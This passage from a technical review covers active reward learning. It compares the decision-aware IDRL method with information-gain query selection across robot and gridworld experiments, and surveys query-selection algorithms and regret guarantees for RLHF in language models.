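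A method can also be designed to tolerate an imperfect planner. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, planned tours for robots that collect data in several regions, with too little battery life to visit all of them. Finding the best tours is computationally intractable, so the system used an approximation. It kept the tours the user had preferred so far and looked for reward weights under which they would do badly. It then planned new tours for those weights and asked the user to compare the two sets. At the end, it returned the preferred tours without planning again, so a failed plan could waste a question but could not replace a good result unless the user chose it by mistake.

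In 200 simulated trials with two robots and 17 real protected areas, the maximum-regret tours earned 95% of the reference reward after 20 questions, compared with 82% for information gain and 68% to 75% for two kinds of random questions. With four robots and randomly generated regions, maximum regret reached 89% and information gain 70%. The rule can therefore work well with an approximate planner. The comparison with information gain is less clear, because the researchers had to change that method substantially after the original version failed on this task.

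*Coactive learning*, in which an expert improves the system's proposals instead of choosing between them, can also work with a weak planner. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) requires only that the solver find a solution that small changes cannot improve. The expert makes a series of small improvements and does not have to find the best solution either. Rules that choose questions by comparing reward functions directly do not need a planner for that step, but they still need one to produce the final policy.

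### Bad questions and bad final policies

A poor final policy doesn't show that the system asked poor questions. Let $\hat{r}$ be the learned reward function, $\pi_{\hat{r}}$ the policy that is really best for it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the planner returns. The regret under the true reward has two parts:

$$G(\pi^*)-G(\hat\pi)=\big[G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_{\hat{r}})\big]+\big[G(\pi_{\hat{r}})-G(\hat\pi)\big]$$

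The first part comes from errors in the learned reward, and the second from the planner's last run. Suppose the delivery robot's user has $r=5$ and the system has learned $r=4$. Route A is best under both. If the planner returns route C, the user's cost is 12 instead of 10, but no further question would have helped. The second part can be negative, because a planner that fails on a wrong reward may happen to find a policy that the user likes better.

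Researchers often judge a learned reward function by training a policy on it, which tests the reward function and the training together. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this method can reject a correct reward function because reinforcement learning failed to optimise it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) likewise notes that it is often unclear whether the reward function or the training has failed. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers do not know how much such evaluations depend on the choice of algorithm, network, computing budget and other settings. Ellis and colleagues give this as a reason to compare reward functions directly.

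In a simulation, it can again help to train a second policy on the true reward and compare the returns of both policies under each reward function. If the second policy scores higher under the learned reward, the planner has failed to optimise that reward. If the first policy, which was trained on the learned reward, scores higher under it but lower under the true reward, the learned reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

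The reference policy can also be poor. When Lindner and colleagues did not know the best policy, they measured regret against a policy trained on the true reward. If that policy has a return of 8 and the learned policy has a return of 9, the measured regret is −1, even if the best possible return is 10. The reward ratios for the data-collecting robots can exceed 1 for the same reason, and a ratio of 95% means 95% of what the approximate planner achieves with the true weights.

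A policy can also perform well even when the learned reward function is poor. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward function can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy from scratch. The neural-network version of IDRL trains its main policy alongside the reward model, so a good score for that policy does not guarantee that the reward function would work for a new robot or a new training run.

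### The missing experiment

None of these studies deliberately varied the planner's quality to see how it affects the choice of questions, and a brief search found no other study that did. The closest is the test of different update frequencies for IDRL's neural-network version, but it cannot separate the effect of outdated candidate policies from that of badly trained ones.

The paper's gridworlds would suit a better experiment because an exact planner is available. Researchers could weaken the planner only when it produces candidate policies and use the exact one for the final policy. Any increase in regret would then come from worse questions. Weakening the planner only for the final policy would measure the regret that comes from planning that policy badly. Repeating both tests with questions chosen by information gain about the reward would show whether planner errors can cancel out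 the advantage of a decision-aware rule.

Experiments provide evidence that planners return suboptimal paths and that maximum regret can still work with an approximate planner. The claim that failed policies attract questions so far rests on the formulas and constructed examples, and nobody has measured how many questions are wasted with a typical planner.

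## How IDRL compares with reducing uncertainty about the whole reward

Almost all the direct evidence on whether IDRL works better than maximizing information gain about the reward comes from the paper that introduced IDRL. Lindner and colleagues ran four groups of experiments, from small environments with an exact planner to simulated robots that learn to run. A program answered every question using the true reward function, which the learner could not see.

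| Tasks | Questions | Runs per task | Result for IDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, Junction, Gridworld | Ratings of states, or comparisons of two states | 30 | Better policies with fewer questions than any other rule |
| Driver | Comparisons of two trajectories | 30 | Lowest regret, but only a small lead over information gain |
| Swimmer-Corridor, Ant-Corridor | Ratings of short clips | 30 | Much lower regret after 20 questions |
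| Eight MuJoCo tasks | Comparisons of two short clips | 5 | Highest average score, but mixed results in individual tasks |

Every experiment included random questions and information gain. Expected policy divergence was tested only in the smaller environments, and maximum regret only in Driver. IDRL was therefore the only decision-aware rule in the two larger groups, so those experiments show how it compares with rules that ignore the choice of policy, but not with other decision-aware rules.

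### Small environments with an exact planner

Chain is a row of 20 states. In the first ten, both actions move the agent right, and only in the last ten can it choose between left and right. Ratings of the first ten states do little to identify the best policy, but choosing questions by information gain spreads them over the whole row, so roughly half are about those states. In Junction, the agent likewise has no choice until it reaches the fork.

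Gridworld is a 10 × 10 grid with two objects of each of ten types. Standing on an object earns a reward between −1 and 1, set by the object's type. Each pair of neighbouring cells has a wall between them with probability 0.3. Lindner and colleagues describe this environment as a test of whether a rule ignores objects that the agent cannot reach.

Unreachable objects are too rare to explain much of IDRL's lead. An interior cell is sealed off on its own only if it has walls on all four sides, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Cells at the edge need fewer walls, but on average fewer than two of the 100 cells are sealed off on their own, and larger enclosed areas are rarer. A question about a type of object becomes useless only if both objects of that type are unreachable. The lead more likely comes from the candidate policies. Once the agent has found a good object, Thompson sampling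 rarely produces a route to types that look worse, so IDRL stops asking about them.

In Gridworld, ten accurate ratings would reveal all the rewards, so IDRL can save only a handful of questions when the expert gives ratings. It can save more when the expert makes comparisons, since each answer is only a yes or no.

### A small lead in the driving simulator

In Driver, IDRL found a better policy with fewer questions than the other rules, but information gain came close.

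The reward in this task has only five weights, for the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading, its distance from the other car, and a constant. Every drive lasts 50 time steps, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't affect comparisons between policies. Most of the other four weights probably affect the best way to drive, so there are few irrelevant questions for information gain to select. Wilde and colleagues found something similar in their version of this simulator, where maximum regret and information gain led to about equally good behaviour.

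### The largest lead

IDRL did best in two tasks that Lindner and colleagues designed themselves. They considered the standard walking tasks too easy for a Gaussian process, because the reward is proportional to forward speed. So they built the corridor described earlier and rewarded the robots for moving forwards before the goal cell and backwards past it. The 39 features of the reward model were forward speed, sideways speed and a constant for each cell.

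After 20 ratings, IDRL's regret was less than a fifth of information gain's with the swimmer and about an eighth with the ant. These conditions suit a decision-aware rule because there are more unknown weights than questions, and the robot can put off learning about distant cells until it can reach them.

Information gain was also a weak baseline here. Its average regret was higher than that of random questions in both corridors, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that IDRL chose useful questions, but weaker evidence about how it compares with information gain in tasks where information gain works well.

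### Eight simulated robots

The last group of experiments used the neural-network version of IDRL on eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks include controlling a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and a four-legged ant, as well as simpler ones such as balancing a pole. Each method received 1,400 comparisons of clips, each 40 time steps long. Lindner and colleagues removed the rule that ends an attempt when a robot falls, because longer attempts are usually better and the rule therefore gives away part of the reward. They also hid the robot's position from the reward model, since the reward depends in a simple way on changes in position.

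To average over tasks with different rewards, they converted each return to a score:

$$G_{\text{norm}}(\pi)=100\cdot\frac{G(\pi)-G(\pi_{\text{rand}})}{G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_{\text{rand}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ acts at random and $\pi^*$ is trained on the true reward, so a score of 0 means performing no better than $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ and 100 means performing as well as $\pi^*$.

On average, IDRL learned good policies significantly faster than methods that chose questions by information gain or at random. It did clearly better than the other methods in Hopper and about as well in Walker2d. In a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, it did worse than choosing questions at random.

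The average alone could be misleading. A method that gained 40 points in one task and lost 5 in each of the other seven would still have a slightly higher average. Each task also had only five runs, so some of the rankings within tasks might change with more runs.

The timing of the questions may have hurt IDRL's performance. IDRL received 350 comparisons before it began to train its policy and the other 1,050 in 1,000 batches of shrinking size. According to the paper's formula, the first batch contained about 140 comparisons, and the first 24 batches contained about half of the 1,050. If the batches were evenly spaced, more than 60% of all the questions came before 2.4% of training was complete, when IDRL had updated its candidate policies only two or three times. The large early batches also made redundant questions more likely, because IDRL doesn't check the questions in a batch for overlap.

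### Better questions or better clips?

In the MuJoCo tasks, IDRL's questions could also include clips of its candidate policies, which the other methods did not have. To measure the effect of these clips, Lindner and colleagues tested a version of IDRL that used the candidate policies to score questions but did not record clips of them.

| Rule | Clips of the current policy only | Clips of the current and candidate policies |
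|---|---|---|
| Random questions | Tested | Not tested |
| Information gain | Tested | Not tested |
| IDRL | Tested, as the reduced version | Tested, as the main version |

The methods in the middle column differ only in their rule for choosing questions. The main version of IDRL uses the same rule as the reduced version but has extra clips to ask about. These improved its result in most tasks, though the reduced version did better in Swimmer. Part of the main version's lead therefore comes from having better clips rather than from its rule. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the choice of available clips causes much of the variation in their results, and suggest trying other ways of exploring.

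Testing the two untested combinations would help to settle this. Each candidate policy is trained on a different plausible reward function, so clips of the candidates should be more varied than clips of a single policy, and any rule might benefit from that. Information gain would no longer be faster if it had to train candidates too, but the test would show how much IDRL's scoring adds when both rules choose from the same clips.

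### A better policy from a less accurate reward function

In the three small environments, Lindner and colleagues measured the policy's regret and the learned reward's error over all states. IDRL had lower regret but usually a larger error. In Driver and Swimmer-Corridor, they measured the angle between the learned and true weights. There too, IDRL's better policies did not depend on a more accurate reward function overall.

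In the food example, with the same variances as before and a robot that can only ask for ratings, a robot using IDRL alternates between asking about the apple and the corn, while one using information gain asks about each of the four foods once, in random order.

| Ratings so far | Rule | Mean squared error over the four foods | Chance of picking the worse route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IDRL | 0.55 | 10% |
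| 2 | Information gain | 0.55 | 28% |
| 4 | IDRL | 0.52 | 7% |
| 4 | Information gain | 0.09 | 10% |

After two ratings, the reward functions learned by the two methods are equally accurate on average, but IDRL's errors are in places that don't matter for choosing a route. After four, information gain chooses a route almost as good as IDRL's, and its reward function is far more accurate. IDRL is most useful when the person will answer only a few questions.

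A large improvement in the reward function can also have little effect on behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tests an early version of the CRED method with 10 simulated users. In a gridworld, CRED reduced reward error by 84% compared with the best rival method, but policy accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points. On street maps, the error fell by 97% and accuracy rose by 1 point. Accuracy on the maps had little room to improve because it was already about 90% before the first question.

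Researchers who want an accurate reward function often choose not to measure regret. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, call regret unsuitable for their work because they study reward learning, not policy optimisation. They instead report how closely the learned weights match the true ones and how well the model predicts new answers. After four ratings in the food example, information gain would be far ahead of IDRL on measures like these but slightly behind on regret.

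### What happens when the environment changes

The errors that IDRL leaves in the reward function may matter if the environment changes. Suppose that, after the four ratings in the table, someone moves the walls so that the robot must choose between the apple and the pear. The robot has a 10% chance of picking the worse route if it learned the reward function by information gain, and a 26% chance if it used IDRL, because with IDRL it never asked about the pear.

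Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL to find a good policy for one environment, and they acknowledge that it may not be the best method for learning a reward function that generalises. They prefer learning reward functions to learning policies directly, partly because policies tend to work poorly in new environments. IDRL gives up some of this advantage of reward learning by focusing on one environment.

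The IDRL paper suggests that a future version could look for a reward function that leads to good policies in a range of environments. In the food example, the designer could give the robot several floor plans and include candidate policies for all of them. If one floor plan had a route to the pear, IDRL would have a reason to ask about the pear. Planning would take longer because the system would need candidate policies for every floor plan.

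*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses several environments but chooses between them by information gain. The expert first demonstrates the task under each set of dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state). The system then picks the dynamics under which another demonstration would be most informative. In small environments with linear rewards, it needed substantially fewer demonstrations than a system that did not choose. The learned reward also works under new dynamics, except for errors in aspects of the reward that no demonstration revealed. A rule that reduces uncertainty about the whole reward can therefore be a better choice when the reward function has to transfer.

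### Simulated answers, tuning and computation

All the answers in the IDRL experiments were simulated. In Driver, the simulated expert used the same linear model as the learner, so the learner's assumptions about the expert were correct. A real person may hesitate, get tired or change their mind. The experiments also didn't test whether people find IDRL's questions easy to answer, although ease of answering is one of the main arguments for using information gain instead of volume removal.

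Lindner and colleagues tuned two settings of the neural-network version, both only on HalfCheetah. They used random questions to choose the number of batches, which may have helped random questions in that task. They then used IDRL to choose how often to update the candidate policies. This should have helped IDRL in HalfCheetah, but IDRL still lost to random questions there. The tuning is unlikely to have produced IDRL's win in Hopper, but other settings might have changed any method's results in the remaining seven tasks.

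A more serious drawback of IDRL is its computing time, which was about 60 hours longer than that of the other methods in the MuJoCo tasks. If a person needed 10 seconds for each comparison, answering all 1,400 would take just under four hours. Even if IDRL reached the same result with half the questions, it would save the person only about two hours and add about 60 hours of computing. That may be worthwhile when the person is a surgeon or the answer requires a laboratory test, but less so when anyone can judge the clips. Lindner and colleagues recommend the method when reducing the number of questions matters more than reducing computation, and present it as an addition to existing methods rather than a replacement.

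### Tests by other researchers

A brief search found no independent replication of Lindner and colleagues' experiments, although their code is public. The closest test is the OPRIDE comparison described earlier, which has its own problems and concerns learning from recorded data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes IDRL as close to its own motivation, but it also uses recorded data, with the system choosing which recorded rewards to reveal.

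Two studies from September 2026 compared choosing questions by information gain with asking random ones in control tasks. They show how much the benefit of choosing questions depends on the conditions, but neither tested IDRL, so we can't tell from them whether it would have done better.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained neural-network reward models on 12 simulated tasks, asking 60 questions after a warm-up set of eight. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the network, including their own, PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF keeps a Gaussian distribution over a few hundred directions in which the network's weights can vary, and updates it after every answer. Throughout learning, they measured how well each method's reward model predicted the answers to new comparisons.

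| Representation of uncertainty | Advantage of information gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation of the whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of last-layer weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

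The advantage is the difference in average log-likelihood, so larger numbers mean better predictions. Choosing questions clearly helped three of the five methods, but which method was used mattered more. When all of them used information gain, PreferenceEKF scored 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout, though some of that lead existed before the first chosen question. IDRL's neural-network version also uses a Laplace approximation, but only for the last layer. A better representation of uncertainty might therefore improve it more than a better acquisition rule.

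Those answers were simulated. When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons that real people had made for an earlier project, information gain did not beat random questions for any of the five methods. None of the reward models predicted these answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while their methods assume a single person. The result is therefore a reason for caution with crowd-sourced answers, but it doesn't show how well the rules work with one real person.

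They also used the learned reward functions to train policies from recorded data. The methods differed markedly in how well they predicted answers, but their policies performed about equally well, and close to policies trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik point out that training on recordings of expert behaviour can produce a good policy even when the rewards are uninformative, so differences between the reward functions may not have shown up with some of the recordings.

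Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied robots that physically assist a person, such as exoskeletons. The robot has to learn how its settings affect the user's body while it learns what the user prefers. In tests with 30 simulated users and eight measured outcomes, predicting preferences with at most 10% errors took about 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by information gain, and 413 with a new rule called Boundary Lookahead. This rule chooses the trial that should most reduce uncertainty across a whole set of settings for which the user's preference is still unclear.

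Information gain also needed fewer questions than random choice when there were few outcomes, but this advantage disappeared as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more. Park and Collins suggest that in a large space, plausible reward functions differ most on combinations of outcomes far from any data, and that information gain keeps selecting questions about those combinations. Their version of the rule also relied on uncertain predictions of what each setting would do, so the result may not hold for a robot that can show the person the exact clips it has chosen.

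Their test of the final policies bears more directly on whether IDRL's rewards would transfer. When the robot could choose any setting, information gain and Boundary Lookahead led to about equally good results after 1,000 comparisons. Park and Collins then restricted four of the eight settings in 210 different ways, as new hardware or safety rules might, and let the robot choose again using what it had already learned. Boundary Lookahead now did best. Two rules for choosing comparisons can therefore do equally well when the robot can choose any setting but differ once its choices are restricted.

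### Which states deserve a label

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied a simpler version of the same problem, in which a system can learn the rewards of only some states in a set of recordings and must choose which ones. They tried several rules of thumb, and the best one depended on the environment. In a gridworld with a cliff, with rewards for 30% of the states, picking states that the current policy visits led to an average return of −93, compared with −1,275 for picking at random. In a task with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, with rewards for half the states, picking at random reached 0.7 out of a possible 1. Rules based on visits or on promising states reached only 0.2 because the recordings seldom passed through the doorway, so those rules missed it.

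The second result also suggests a risk for IDRL. If its candidate policies have not yet found the doorway, IDRL is unlikely to ask about what lies behind it.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried picking each state by how much its reward would improve the final policy. They calculated this by training a policy for each state they could add and measuring that policy's true return. The method came close to the best possible selection in the small environments, which supports the idea behind decision-aware rules. But choosing 25 of 50 states this way takes 950 rounds of training and evaluation. A system that is still learning the reward also cannot measure the true return, so IDRL has to estimate the benefit of a question from its own uncertain reward model.

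## Selecting prompts and responses for language models by regret: algorithms and guarantees

Finding the best policy is simpler for a language model that answers one prompt at a time than for a robot. A robot needs a planner because each action affects which states it can reach next. For the language model, researchers usually treat the whole response as a single action, so the best policy gives the best response to each prompt. A program can find that response under a sampled reward function by scoring a list of responses and taking the one with the highest score.

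The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu and colleagues describe in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate responses written by people. They then show people a prompt $x$ with two responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward model $r(x,a)$ to the answers, where $a$ is a response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model $\pi$ so that it maximizes

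$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,a)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because it might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. A query in this setting is a prompt with two responses. Developers commonly pick the prompts at random and let the model generate both responses.

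Theorists treat the choice of queries as a contextual dueling bandit. In a dueling bandit, a learner looks for the best of several options by comparing two at a time. According to *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), the dueling bandit problem dates from 2012, and researchers added contexts in 2015. Here the context is the prompt and the options are the responses to it, so the learner can only compare responses to the same prompt. Some algorithms choose the prompt, some choose the responses, and some choose both.

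### Two ways to count mistakes

Cumulative regret adds up the reward lost on every response that the system shows while it is learning:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\max_a r(x_t,a)-\frac{r(x_t,a_t)+r(x_t,a'_t)}{2}\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two responses in round $t$. The suboptimality gap ignores them and measures only the final policy $\hat\pi$, on the prompt where it does worst:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\max_x\left[\max_a r(x,a)-r(x,\hat\pi(x))\right]$$

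The gap is the regret that IDRL tries to reduce, but measured on the worst prompt instead of as an average. It suits a developer who pays raters before releasing a model, while cumulative regret suits a chatbot in daily use because users have to read its poor responses.

The two measures can lead to different questions. Suppose a system thinks a user is equally likely to prefer detail or brevity. It can ask the user to compare a long paragraph with a short one, where the user's favourite has a reward of 1.1 and the other 0.9. Or it can ask about a ten-page essay and a single word. Both of these responses are useless, but a user who likes detail gives the essay a reward of −10 and the word −12.2, and a user who likes brevity reverses these rewards.

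| Comparison | Information about the user | Added to cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short paragraph | 0.007 bits | 0.1 |
| Essay and single word | 0.53 bits | 12.2 |

The second comparison provides about 73 times as much information but adds 122 times as much regret. The system should keep comparing paragraphs if the goal is to minimize cumulative regret, but show the essay and the word if only the final policy matters.

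Cumulative regret also makes little sense when the system picks its own prompts. It could pick one prompt whose best response it has already found, show only that response, and have no regret. The algorithms below that choose prompts therefore have guarantees on the suboptimality gap instead.

### Choosing the prompt as well as the responses

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, proposed an algorithm called AE-Borda. It scores each response by its Borda value, the probability that a person would prefer it to a randomly chosen response to the same prompt. From the answers so far, the system estimates this probability and puts an upper and a lower limit around it, $\overline f(x,a)$ and $\underline f(x,a)$. It then picks the prompt

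$$x_t\in\arg\max_x\left[\max_a\overline f(x,a)-\max_a\underline f(x,a)\right]$$

Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each.

| Prompt | Limits for response A | Limits for response B | Highest upper limit | Highest lower limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.10–0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The estimate for response B to the first prompt is the most uncertain, but this response cannot be the best one, so that uncertainty does not affect the score. The system picks the second prompt, where either response might be the best. AE-Borda's rule for choosing prompts is therefore decision-aware.

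For the chosen prompt, the system takes the response with the highest upper limit and compares it with a random one. At the end, it gives each prompt the response that had the highest lower limit at any point during learning.

Mehta and colleagues proved that, with high probability and a linear model with $d$ features, the gap after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{L_1\,d\log T}{\sqrt T}$$

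Ignoring the logarithm, halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. The constant $L_1$ reflects how little the Borda value may change for a given difference in reward. The proof also requires the reward and the Borda value to be smooth functions of the same features, with a known bound on how much they vary.

They tested AE-Borda on 10 random reward functions, with one number describing the prompt and another the response. Each run used 500 comparisons, the first 25 chosen at random. AE-Borda had lower regret on both the median and the worst prompt than a version that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random. The improvement therefore came from the choice of prompts.

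Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, objected to the random second response. It will usually lose, so the answer reveals little. They also pointed out that under the Bradley-Terry model, the Borda value is generally not linear in the features when the reward is. Their own algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and both responses. It assumes a linear reward $\theta^{\top}\phi(x,a)$, where the features $\phi$ might come from the last layer of a language model, and selects

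$$(x_t,a_t,a'_t)\in\arg\max_{x,a,a'}\sqrt{\mathbf{z}^{\top}H_t^{-1}\mathbf{z}},\qquad \mathbf{z}=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')$$

The matrix $H_t$ is the one in the Laplace approximation that IDRL uses with neural networks, so the formula gives the standard deviation of the difference in reward between the two responses. The final policy picks the response with the highest reward under the average of all the estimates of $\theta$ made along the way. With a fixed limit on the size of $\theta$, and leaving out logarithms, the gap is at most of order

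$$d\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},\qquad \kappa=\max\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a person prefers one response to another, and the maximum covers all pairs and all permitted reward functions. If rewards can differ by up to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, and if they can differ by up to 10, it is about 22,000. Das and colleagues' limit grows with the square root of $\kappa$, which is about 12 in the first case, while they calculate that the limit for AE-Borda grows with $\kappa$ itself. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar exponential dependence in earlier limits on cumulative regret. Later work avoids this dependence by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards.

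Das and colleagues also proved that picking prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of $N$ prompts depend on the same feature, and the odd one depends mainly on another. With 1,000 prompts and 50 comparisons, a learner that picks at random has at least a 90% chance of never asking about the odd prompt and choosing the worse response to it, which loses 6.9 in reward. APO would ask about the odd prompt by its second question, because asking about the other prompts doesn't reduce uncertainty about the second feature. The example depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt, since the loss averaged over all 1,000 prompts is only 0.007.

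APO's guarantee is about the quality of the final policy, but its formula does not depend on whether either response could be the best. For their experiments, Das and colleagues used a simpler matrix that treats all answers as equally noisy. This version ranks questions exactly as information gain about the reward does in a Gaussian model, so APO is in effect a parameter-entropy rule. The guarantee holds because accurate estimates of every difference in reward are enough to identify the best response. But APO may compare two responses that are both certain to lose to a third. In tests with GPT-2 and another small language model, its policies beat those trained on randomly chosen comparisons 60 to 40, but the tests did not include a decision-aware rule.

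### Drawing two possible winners

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, leave the prompt to chance and choose only the responses. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, generates 100 responses. The reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input called an index. Each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function, so one network does the work of an ensemble. Double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced for dueling bandits in 2016, then picks two responses:

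1. Draw an index and take the response with the highest reward under it.
2. Draw another index and take the response with the highest reward under that one.
3. If both draws give the same response, repeat the second draw. After a fixed number of failures, pick the second response at random.

Suppose three responses have probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2% of being the best. If the system draws two responses according to these probabilities, redrawing the second until it differs from the first, it compares the two most likely to be best 94% of the time.

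Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this method with infomax, which selects the two responses for which the predicted preference varies most between indices. Like other parameter-entropy rules, infomax may pick two poor responses because their ranking is uncertain. The researchers suggest this may be why double Thompson sampling did better in their tests with simulated raters. The paper reports experiments but does not prove any theorems.

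Like IDRL's candidate set, double Thompson sampling can miss an option with a small chance of being best. Unlike IDRL, it ignores how much reward is at stake. It also cannot find a response that the language model didn't generate. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's responses is excellent, a list of 100 will contain an excellent one less than 10% of the time.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, make the second choice adjustable. The system draws the first response by Thompson sampling and then scores every possible rival $a'$:

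$$J_\alpha(a')=\alpha\,\tilde S_{\text{win}}(a')+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde S_{\text{var}}(a')$$

The first score is high for rivals that are likely to win, and the second is high for rivals whose chance of beating the first response is most uncertain. The system rescales both scores to the same mean and spread. It favors strong rivals at $\alpha=1$ and uncertain ones at $\alpha=0$. It estimates the uncertainty with a Laplace approximation of the reward model's last layer, as IDRL's neural-network version does.

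The evidence for mixing the two aims is uneven. When Cercola and colleagues used the method to find the lowest point of a two-dimensional function, $\alpha=0.5$ needed the fewest comparisons over 38 runs. With a small language model and 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was about the same at $\alpha=0$ (59.6%), 0.5 (59.7%) and 1 (59.3%). With 3,500 comparisons, $\alpha=1$ did best at 63.5%, but this was a single run. The researchers suggest that exploring matters less once the reward model is fairly accurate. They give no guarantee for the method.

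### Adding the value of information to the reward

When every poor response counts, a system has to weigh what it would learn from a response against how good the response is. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, add the two together. In each round, the system picks the policy

$$\pi_t\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}_t]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,I_\pi(\mathcal{E};h_t\mid\mathcal{D}_t)$$

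Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, including its reward function, and $h_t$ is what the system would observe if it used the policy. The system generates one response with this policy and another with a fixed baseline policy, asks which is better, and updates its posterior. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds, because information is more useful when the system has more rounds to use it.

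Despite the similar name, this rule differs from IDRL in both terms. The first counts the quality of the behaviour shown during learning and the second seeks information about the environment as a whole, whereas IDRL does neither. To keep the second term manageable, Qi and colleagues group environments that give each policy nearly the same return, and seek information only about which group is correct. This removes some detail that could not matter much to any policy, but it doesn't focus on the policies that might be best.

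For a linear contextual dueling bandit, they prove that the regret, averaged over the prior, is at most

$$2\sqrt{d\,T\log K(\epsilon)}+T\epsilon+T_0$$

where $K(\epsilon)$ measures how many groups are needed at precision $\epsilon$, and $T_0$ does not depend on $T$. With a fine enough precision, and leaving out logarithms, this grows as $\sqrt{dT}$. An earlier Thompson sampling method had a limit of order $d\sqrt T$. The proof assumes that the posterior eventually settles on the true environment, and it holds only for a sufficiently large number of rounds. Its regret also leaves out the baseline responses, although a user would have to read those too.

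Forming the groups takes too much computation, so Qi and colleagues propose an approximation that adds a bonus to the reward of each action. The bonus is larger where the plausible environments differ more from their average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize the total, and the limit on regret keeps the same order. However, both versions calculate the information as if the system saw the numerical rewards, but it learns only which response the person prefers. The bonus may therefore overstate what a comparison can teach. The case for the method is so far theoretical.

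### One algorithm with two settings

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat both measures of regret with a single algorithm. It covers tasks with many steps, so it compares whole trajectories, of which a response to a prompt is the simplest case. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights $\hat\theta_t$ to the answers so far.
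2. Draw random weights $\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal{N}(s\,\hat\theta_t,\;\beta_t^2V_t^{-1})$, where $V_t^{-1}$ is largest in the directions about which the answers reveal least.
3. Train a policy for the drawn weights.
4. Ask the person to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

The switch $s$ is either 1 or 0. With $s=1$, the draws centre on the current estimate, as in Thompson sampling, so the system mostly shows behaviour that could be the best. With $s=0$, the draws centre on zero. The system then disregards what it has learned about which behaviour is good and tries whatever might reveal more about uncertain features. Leaving out logarithms, the guarantees are

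$$R(T)\lesssim\sqrt{\kappa\,d^3\,T}\quad(s=1),\qquad \mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d^3}{T}}\quad(s=0)$$

The gap here is an average over starting states, not a worst case. With $s=0$, cumulative regret may grow in proportion to $T$, because the system can keep showing very poor behaviour. With $s=1$, the average regret per round shrinks, but the last policy is not guaranteed to be good. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could both shrink average regret and guarantee a good last policy.

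Like APO, the version with a guarantee for the final policy explores without regard to which policies might be best. IDRL has the same goal and limits its questions to policies that might be best, but it has no comparable guarantee.

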